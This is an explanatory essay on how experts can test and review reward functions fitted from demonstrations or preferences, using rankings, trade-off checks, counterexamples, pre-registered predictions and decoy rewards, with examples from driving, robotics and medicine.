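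Some of the programs are also easy to review. One rewards an agent for setting a timer on an Android phone. It gives 0.2 points for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for entering correct digits, and 100 when the digits match the request. According to a comment, a match counts as success even if the timer has not started. Someone who asks for a timer usually wants it to run, so a reader can object to that specific rule.

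The same program treats a number without a unit as minutes, and defaults to one minute if the request contains no number. Most readers would accept both rules, but they can't tell from the code whether the rules came from the demonstrations or from the language model's general knowledge. Readers who find the rules sensible are drawing on much the same general knowledge.

The program for the hopping robot is harder to judge because it refers to the robot's state only as numbered variables. For variables 0 and 1, the code adds

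2 × min(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x) = −2|x|

The comments describe the first term as a bonus for negative values, which were typical of the expert. But min(0, x) is negative whenever x is, so the term lowers the reward. Together, the two terms penalise any departure from zero. A reviewer who relied on the comments would approve a bonus that the program does not give. Working through the arithmetic would reveal the mismatch, but the reviewer would still need to know what the variables measured to judge whether the penalty made sense.

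People also choose the examples of bad behaviour, and these strongly affect what the program has to detect. For the timer and two stopwatch tasks, the examples came from other apps, such as Calculator and Settings, so a program could separate many of them from the expert's states just by recognising the Clock app. In one grid-world task, the model often ignored the order in which the agent had to open two doors. Sapora and colleagues say that treating everything the learning agent does as bad behaviour would easily fix this, as would adding a relevant bad example. Someone would have to notice the mistake before adding that example.

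Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model's strong prior knowledge explains why it needs so few demonstrations. To reduce the risk that it was remembering published tasks, they invented three new ones. The table shows how often trained agents succeeded:

| New task | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the generated program |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object between two others | 9% | 9% |
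| Open the door that matches a key | 79% | 35% |
| Move two balls into the correct rooms | 0% | 0% |

Only the door task is informative, since agents rarely or never succeeded at the others even with the true reward. On that task, the generated program did less than half as well as the true reward. Across the whole collection, by contrast, a single program for all the tasks came close to the true reward, with 92% success against 95%. One would expect this difference if familiarity helped the model, but a single task is weak evidence.

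### Language models as stakeholder, facilitator and judge

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) gives language models an even larger role. Its method, EARS, fits weights to preferences instead of recorded behaviour, so it is not strictly inverse reinforcement learning. But it also produces a weighted sum of a few features for an expert to review.

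One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from the task, decide which aims are measurable, write code for a feature that measures each one, and guess its range. For pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people in a critical condition, the strictness of the lockdown and hospital capacity. The system then draws values from these ranges to create pairs of outcomes, and asks which outcome in each pair is better. Many of the outcomes could never happen, but the answers still narrow down the feature weights.

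In one setting, a language model also answers these questions after reading a description of the objectives. The features, their ranges and the preferences then all come from the same model, Gemini 3. It presumably learned from much of the same writing as a human expert, so, like a designer who shares the expert's assumptions, it is likely to produce a reward that looks sensible to that expert whether or not the reward is right.

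Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the result with an independent true reward that other researchers had written for the same simulator, rather than relying on whether it looked sensible. They ranked 500 simulated histories by each reward and, as in the hunger experiment, scored how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 as a perfect match.

The table compares EARS with asking a language model to write the reward directly. Both methods received either a realistic description, like one a careful stakeholder might write, or a more detailed one written by a model that had seen the true reward's code.

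| True objective | Direct, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct, detailed | EARS, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: strict and steady lockdown | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Diabetes: low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: high speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.27 | Below 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

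On a sixth objective, which balanced lockdown strictness against infections, EARS reached only 0.32 with the detailed description. The scores are averages over three runs, so the small differences mean little, but the improvement on the first diabetes objective is large.

EARS did worst on two objectives, one that balances strictness against infections and one that balances speed against distance. Sensible features for these are easy to choose, but it is hard to decide how much each should count. This doesn't explain every result, since EARS did well on the diabetes objective that combines cost with the risk of death. Still, a traffic engineer would probably approve a reward based on speed and following distance whether it scored 0.95 or 0.20. Without the true reward, nobody could have told from that approval which score it had.

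In another setting, the researchers derived the preferences from the true reward, and EARS scored 0.90 on the objective of high traffic speed. The true reward cannot be computed for invented outcomes that consist only of feature totals, so they fitted a substitute to the rankings of the same 500 histories that they used for scoring. The score is therefore not fully independent, and it mainly shows how well the features can express the true objective when the preferences are nearly ideal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether human stakeholders could give useful answers about impossible outcomes.

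A language model can also edit features in response to a complaint. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a person who tells a robot not to spill coffee on a laptop. The model adds a feature for distance from the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics and removes a feature about a bowl. Demonstrations then determine the features' weights. Broadening can help a lot. In a test that required it, a method that could only add features scored 0.59 out of 1.

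The method assumes that language models can make reasonable guesses about what people usually want. A reviewer would probably make similar guesses, and approve of protecting all electronics without knowing whether this person minds coffee near a calculator. The simulated tests do not settle whether such guesses fit a particular person, because their true rewards follow the same common sense. In one, the robot has to avoid a stove and a kettle but not a fridge, so a high score shows that the model classifies hot appliances as the researchers do. For someone with unusual preferences, removing features is riskier than broadening them, because demonstrations cannot give weight to a feature that the model has deleted.

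### Features without names

The most thorough way to avoid a designer's list is to learn features that nobody has described. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, do this with preference rankings, the kind of data also used to train chatbot reward models. A person ranks videos of a robot in sets of three. An image-processing network turns each video frame into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network until the best video's numbers are closer to the second-ranked video's than to the worst's. The reward for new behaviour then depends on how closely its numbers match those of behaviour the person prefers.

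In one test, the robot had to pick up a bag of crisps by its edges without crushing the contents. Across this and two other tasks with a real robot, the method needed about a fifth as much human preference data. It started from 20 human rankings and used the learned reward to generate more. Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day.

The designers still assume that videos of similar quality should have similar features, even though nobody has to decide in advance that the edges of the bag matter. Suppose the best video shows the robot lifting the bag by its edges, the second-best shows it gently gripping the middle, and the worst shows it gripping the edges but dropping the bag. Training would then make the best video's features more like those of the second video than those of the worst, even if the person cares about how the robot holds the bag.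 The choice of videos also matters, because if the robot always moves slowly when it grips the edges, the rankings cannot show whether the person prefers the grip or the speed.

This method avoids circular approval of a feature list because there is no list to approve. An expert can watch what the robot does but cannot read its priorities from unnamed numbers. A researcher could try to interpret the numbers by finding images with similar values and labelling the pattern "holds the bag by the edges". A reviewer who already believed that the edges mattered would find the label convincing, even if the numbers tracked speed. Unless someone tested whether the label fitted, the circularity would have moved from choosing the features to naming them.

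## What an expert can still test when features are learned

The label "holds the bag by the edges" is a testable guess about what a string of numbers measures. An expert who cannot read a learned reward can still answer questions about behaviour, and some of the answers provide information that was not used to fit the reward. Four tasks can produce such answers.

| Task | What the expert supplies | What counts against the reward |
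|---|---|---|
| Name a feature | Predictions of its value in new cases | The predictions are wrong |
| Rank behaviour | An order of preference | The reward gives a different order |
| State a trade-off | The most risk worth taking for some gain | The reward accepts much more risk, or much less |
| Find a counterexample | Two outcomes that differ in something important | The reward scores them equally, or the wrong way round |

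The last three tests also work for hand-designed features, because they don't require anyone to read a list of weights. If the reward is supposed to explain a particular driver's behavior, the expert should say which drive that driver would have chosen, not which is better.

### Naming a feature and predicting its value

In a naming test, the expert watches videos in which a learned feature has a high value and others in which it has a low one, then writes down what the feature seems to measure. The researchers then show new videos without the values, and the expert predicts in which ones the feature is high. If the name is wrong, some predictions should fail.

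The new videos have to distinguish between the likely explanations of a feature. Suppose the expert thinks the feature measures the robot's grip, but it really tracks speed. If slow movement and an edge grip go together in 16 of 20 new videos, and the other four break the pattern, the expert will predict 16 correctly despite being wrong about the feature. Random guessing would do that well only about once in 170 attempts, so the result looks convincing, but only the four exceptions could expose the mistake. The researchers would learn more from 20 videos in which the robot grips the edges while moving quickly or the middle while moving slowly.

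Researchers who study language models run naming tests on a large scale, usually with another language model instead of an expert. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the activity inside a model as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The naming model reads passages that activate a feature and proposes a description. It must then use the description to identify which words in other passages activate the feature.

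Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to features from trained language models and from copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In the larger models, features from the copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, even though the copies had learned nothing. Scores fell to about chance when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, so the test does not give high scores to all features.

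The names for the random features were not necessarily wrong. Many of these features responded to only one word or a handful of words, which made them easy to name and predict. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, but the naming score did not capture that difference. A correct name for a reward feature likewise tells researchers what the feature measures, but not whether the agent's reward depends on it. For example, an expert could correctly name a feature for the colour of the bag even if the colour had no effect on the agent's reward.

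In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result using a different method. They trained autoencoders with some parts held at or near their random starting values. The best of these scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although these designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. This is worrying for rewards because a pedestrian on a central island is rare but matters a great deal.

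Other tests separate real features from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of such tests, found that features from a trained model clearly beat those from a random one on most measures that use human-labelled concepts, but only slightly on naming scores. The random model's features scored higher on one of the labelled measures. A naming test for a reward therefore needs a second step to check that the reward depends on the named quantity, for example by comparing the reward's scores for two clips that differ only in the robot's grip. These studies used automated scores and did not involve rewards, so they do not show how well a human expert would do at either step.

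### Ranking what the agent does

An expert who can't say what a feature measures can usually say which of two recorded drives was better. Muslimani and colleagues turned such judgements into the score that helped people choose between rewards in the hunger task. They call it the trajectory alignment coefficient, a trajectory being one complete record of behaviour. The expert ranks several trajectories, the researchers add up the reward that each one collects, and the coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

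σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only for the expert. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, it is (P − Q)/(P + Q).

Their driving example has four outcomes, one of which is a gamble:

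| Outcome | Total reward | Rank by reward | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of arriving, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under the reward. Most people would rather stay at home than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Four outcomes make six pairs, and the two rankings put five of them in the same order and one in the opposite order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

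Someone who read only the three basic values might well approve them, since arriving is good, parking is neutral and crashing is five times as bad as arriving is good. The ranking shows only roughly how much worse someone believes a crash should be. Any crash penalty above 90, whether 91 or a million, makes the gamble worse than parking and gives a perfect score.

The coefficient also weights every disagreement equally. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so a reward that reversed a single pair would score 0.97, even if that pair was a fatal crash and a short delay. An expert should therefore see the reversed pairs as well as the score.

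Ranking has one clear advantage over reading weights. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged in tasks that continue indefinitely, if the compared trajectories start from the same distribution of situations. For example, the bonus and penalty at the commuter's bridge would not affect the ranking of routes.

The choice of trajectories also matters. If they all come from quiet roads, the expert cannot find a fault that appears only in traffic. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied behaviour from agents trained on different rewards. In the hunger task, scores based on 12 trajectories chosen this way agreed closely with scores based on 1,200.

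### The Lunar Lander study

Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than setting the weights from scratch. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task by having 11 people who use reinforcement learning in their work tune eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. An expert had already watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing attempt in each.

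All participants could see 15 of the pairs and the total reward that their current weights gave to each clip. Six also saw the alignment coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. On average, the spacecraft landed on the pad 63% of the time for people who saw the coefficient and 20% for those who didn't, a difference that was just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). People who saw the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload.

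The individual results, in order of the final coefficient, are more mixed than the averages:

| Coefficient | Saw the coefficient? | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

The rewards with the three lowest scores all failed, and the two with the highest scores succeeded. Between 0.61 and 0.75, the coefficient predicted success poorly. One reward scored 0.68, which without ties means it agreed with the expert on 84% of the pairs, but it never produced a landing, while another that scored 0.62 always did. A single participant also accounts for the entire 20% average in the group without the coefficient.

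The study provides limited evidence about expert review because the expert was one of the researchers, and the researchers assumed that the eight features were sufficient to describe the task. So the experiment tested whether rankings help people find good weights for a list of features already assumed to be right.

The participants who saw the coefficient also changed their weights an average of 44 times while watching it. A high final score partly reflects this repeated adjustment, for the same reason that an expert's approval of a third revision is weaker evidence than approval of a first. The landings were a fairer test because nobody had tuned the weights to them directly. When there is no such outcome to test against, researchers should hold back some of the expert's rankings and test against them only once.

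The same paper describes a way to fit weights to an expert's preferences automatically. The method largely ignores pairs that the reward gets badly wrong, so that a few mistaken judgements don't distort the fit. Muslimani and colleagues note that such pairs can come from human error or from context that the features don't capture, so they are worth showing to the expert again. If the expert stands by a judgement that no set of weights can reproduce, the list of features may be missing something.

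### How much risk a reward accepts

Rankings don't determine the size of a trade-off, but researchers can ask about that directly. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. These rewards were handwritten, but they point out that nearly all the checks apply equally well to learned rewards.

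One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nobody should prefer the crash. Of the nine rewards with enough detail for the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher total. Knox illustrates this in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* with a car that earns 1 point for each of four steps forward and loses 1 point for crashing. It finishes with 3 points, while the parked car has 0.

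One of the seven comes from *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2019). A car driving straight at the speed with the highest reward gains 4.9 points every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracts 10 points. A collision therefore cancels the reward from about 0.2 seconds of driving at that speed.

The two rewards that passed this check failed a stricter one, which uses what economists call an indifference point. Let p be the chance of arriving safely, with a crash otherwise. The indifference point is the value of p at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

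G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for an outcome. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave 1 point for crossing a junction, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. Leaving out the small time penalty and counting a parked car as zero gives

0 = p − 10(1− p), so p = 10/11

A car that crashed once for every ten successful crossings would score exactly the same as a parked one, and a slightly safer car would score higher. Yet a reviewer who read the weights would see a reward for arriving, a much larger penalty for crashing and a mild penalty for delay, all with the right sign and in a sensible order of size.

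Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points to kilometres driven per collision and compared them with rough estimates for American drivers. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old has. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. A learning agent that crashes often may respond to a high penalty by not moving, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a competent driver or gradually raise the penalty to its proper value. The problem doesn't arise for a reward meant to describe a driver, since nobody trains an agent on it.

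For a fitted reward, one of the most useful questions to ask an expert is how large the penalty for a crash should be, because the records may contain almost no information about it. If the recorded drivers never crashed, the data suggest a large penalty but don't show how large, and the fitted number depends mostly on the method's built-in preference for small weights. An expert on road safety can supply a figure that neither the data nor the feature list determined.

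The expert may not have a firm figure, and different people accept different risks. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, which lets the expert use some public standards. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. By that standard, a detour that removes a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth taking if it costs less than $11.60. But this is a government's trade-off, and a recorded driver in a hurry may have made a different one.

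### Looking for counterexamples

In the previous tasks the researchers choose the comparison, but an expert can also search for a pair of outcomes that the reward ranks in the wrong order. One such pair is enough to show a fault, and the expert doesn't need to know which feature or weight caused it.

Knox and colleagues give an example of how a feature that looks harmless, the share of the route a car has completed, can miss an important difference. One taxi service always drops its passengers exactly halfway. Another takes them all the way on half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both complete half the route on average, so the feature cannot separate them, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Asking a reviewer whether progress matters would not have revealed this problem, because the reviewer would have said yes.

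A counterexample can also show that the reward has no feature for something important. The expert looks for two cases in which every feature has the same value but something important differs. In the kerb example, two drives could match in progress and distance from the kerb, while only one passed close to people on a central island. The fitted reward must score them equally, but a driving instructor would not. Knox and colleagues compared the ten detailed rewards with a list of eight things that matter in driving, including passengers' comfort, fuel and the law. By their own judgement, which they call highly subjective, every reward left out at least one of the eight.

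For learned features, researchers can search the records for pairs of cases with nearly identical feature values and ask the expert whether anything important differs. This would help uncover aims that people forget to mention. An intensivist who doesn't think to list a low vasopressor dose as an aim might still notice that the dose matters when comparing two patients with the same blood pressure, one on a far higher dose.

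Computers can help generate the comparisons. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes a method that generates an alternative to part of a recorded trajectory and shows a person both, with the average reward for each. The alternatives are always feasible, so the person never judges an impossible outcome. Knox and colleagues propose a similar step for behaviour that already looks wrong. They change the trajectory as little as possible to remove the fault, then check whether its total reward falls, which would mean that the reward encourages the fault.

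An expert's failure to find a counterexample is only weak support for the reward. The search may have been short, or the expert may have overlooked the same thing as the designers. Researchers can measure how thoroughly an expert searches by planting a few known faults in other rewards and counting how many the expert finds.

### Predictions and outside reviewers

Researchers who still want an overall verdict on a reward can make an expert's approval more informative by changing when they ask, whom they ask and what else they show.

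The expert can write down predictions before the fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. This happened because the statistics did not correct for the number of places the researchers had looked. The paper notes that after psychologists found widespread false positives in their own field, one of their reforms was pre-registration, which means recording the hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

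Asking the intensivist for a prediction first would have helped in the blood-pressure study, where he or she accepted a boundary at 47 after seeing it. Suppose that a wrong fit is equally likely to put the boundary anywhere between 40 and 80, and that a right fit puts it in the expert's predicted range 90% of the time. If that range is 10 units wide, a wrong fit lands in it 25% of the time, so a correct prediction is 3.6 times as likely with a right fit as with a wrong one. If the range is 30 units wide, it is only 1.2 times as likely.

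Committing to predictions in advance does not correct a shared mistake. A driving instructor would predict a positive weight on distance from the kerb, and the wrong fit would match that prediction. The most useful predictions are about cases where the shared belief and a rival explanation imply different behaviour, such as how this driver will act on a road with a central island.

Researchers can also pick reviewers who had no part in choosing the features, and show them the recorded cases before the feature list, since the list may limit what the reviewers look for. The reason for using outsiders is the argument about shared beliefs, not experimental evidence. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had only one reviewer, so they could not compare an outsider's verdict with an insider's. An outsider from the same profession may still share the belief that needs testing.

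### Decoy rewards

Researchers can measure part of the problem by mixing real rewards with deliberately wrong decoys. The reviewer judges them all in random order without knowing which are which. Suppose there are ten of each, and the reviewer approves nine of the real ones.

| Real fits approved | Decoys approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Belief after approval, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
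| 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4.5 | 82% |

The first result could easily be luck. If a reviewer approved 16 of the 20 rewards at random, those 16 would include at least nine of the ten real ones 29% of the time. For the second result, the chance is 0.3%. Most projects have only one reward to review, so the ten real fits would have to come from ten different agents, such as ten drivers, because ten fits to the same records would mostly repeat one another.

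The simplest decoys come from scrambled data. Researchers shuffle the recorded actions among the situations, then run the same fitting method with the same features and restrictions. Keeping the restrictions is important. The ventilator study allowed only positive weights, so every decoy would also have had positive weights, and a reviewer who checked the signs would have approved them all. Scrambling also tends to produce small weights, because the actions no longer follow from the situations. Researchers should rescale all the reward weight vectors to the same length, or the reviewer could spot the decoys by their size.

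Rewards fitted to other agents make harder decoys. In the second half of the Lunar Lander paper, Muslimani and colleagues fitted rewards to rankings of races in the video game Gran Turismo 7. The reward for aggressive driving had a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and almost none on collisions. The reward for timid driving had no weight on overtaking and a penalty of 2.4 for collisions. A driving instructor should be able to match these to the two styles. *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a harder case, with two rewards fitted to a high-performing person and two to a low-performing person on the same task. A reviewer who could not tell the pairs apart would have little basis for approving any of the four as a description of the person it was fitted to.

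A limited literature search found no reward study in which reviewers saw decoys. In one of the two closest examples, the sepsis team fitted rewards to shuffled scores, but judged them by their correlation with patients' outcomes instead of showing them to reviewers. In the other, Kaur and colleagues showed people false charts, but the charts described a model that predicted income rather than a reward.

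### What randomisation tests have shown

Scrambled decoys adapt an idea from research on image recognition. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a neural network to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the maps for normally trained networks with maps for two kinds of broken network. They made one kind by replacing the learned parameters with random ones, and the other by training a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels.

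Two of the methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, gave almost the same map even after the network's parameters were randomised. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in an image without using the network. Two others, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should. Maps from some other methods still showed the outline of a bird after randomisation, though the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. An analyst who judged by eye could have accepted the map from a broken network, because the outline that made it look plausible came from the input image. A well-chosen feature list can make a reward look plausible in the same way.

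Yona and Greenfeld (2021) complicate these results in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that the test pictures usually contained one centred object. A good map for a trained network highlights that object, but a random network may respond to it too, so the maps can look alike even when the method is sound. They built tasks with a known right answer. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation did change with training and highlighted the correct object. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a method can fail because of the task chosen, and that passing may be too weak a test to show which methods are good.

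A reviewer may approve a decoy because it is nearly right. Almost all drivers avoid collisions, so a reward fitted to the wrong driver will also penalize them. The comparison is more informative if the real agent and the decoy differ in something the reviewer claims to know about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a range of partly broken comparisons rather than a single random one, because each tests something different. To make such decoys for a reward, researchers might scramble only the night-time records, or only one doctor's decisions.

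Passing a decoy test shows that the reviewer's verdict depends on the data, but not that the approved rewards are true. In the kerb example, real records produce a large positive weight on distance from the kerb, and scrambled records would not. An instructor could approve the real fit, reject every decoy and still be wrong about the driver. The ratio of 4.5 is for real data against scrambled data, and the ratio for right rewards against wrong ones could be much lower.

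To test whether the instructor would notice that error, researchers need decoys that contain it. They could simulate drivers who avoid pedestrians and are indifferent to the kerb, then fit a reward with pedestrians left off the feature list. They would show this reward to the instructor. Because the researchers wrote the true reward, they would know that the fitted kerb weight was wrong. The share of these decoys that the instructor approved would estimate the chance of missing this mistake.

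### Shared assumptions in rankings and trade-offs

One objection is that an expert's rankings come from the same training as the expert's opinion of a table of weights. If doctors and designers both believe that blood pressure should stay above 65, the designers will build the reward around that threshold and the doctors will rank patients by it. The alignment coefficient will then be high even if the doctors in the recorded data had a different aim.

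The circularity objection holds for beliefs that both went into the reward and determine the expert's ranking. It is weaker when the expert can see something the features leave out. For example, an instructor who watches a video of the drive sees the pedestrians, whether or not the designers included them as a feature. An expert who ranks only feature totals, as with the invented outcomes in EARS, doesn't have this advantage.

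The circularity objection also has less force for trade-offs. The people who set a crash penalty of 10 against a reward of 1 for a successful crossing surely agreed with any reviewer that crashes are bad, but probably none of them would have accepted one crash for every ten successful crossings. Their choice of features reflected their shared belief about what matters and in which direction, but not their beliefs about amounts, so asking a reviewer about amounts could still have revealed a problem with the reward.

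Experts can also be wrong about consequences, and they may rank a familiar procedure above one that works better. Showing them what happened next should help. *RLHS* (2025) compared chatbots trained with ordinary human-feedback methods to chatbots trained on feedback that took simulated later consequences into account. In a study with online participants, the second group scored higher on both true utility and the ratings people gave in hindsight. By the same reasoning, a doctor who ranks treatments should see how the patients fared, unless the aim is to predict what another doctor chose without knowing the outcomes.

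When the reward is meant to explain particular people's decisions, researchers can hold back some of those decisions and test how well the expert and the fitted reward each predict them. An intensivist who relies on the guidelines will predict badly for nights when the recorded doctors were short of beds. If the reward produces the same errors on those nights, the expert agrees with it because both reflect the guidelines.
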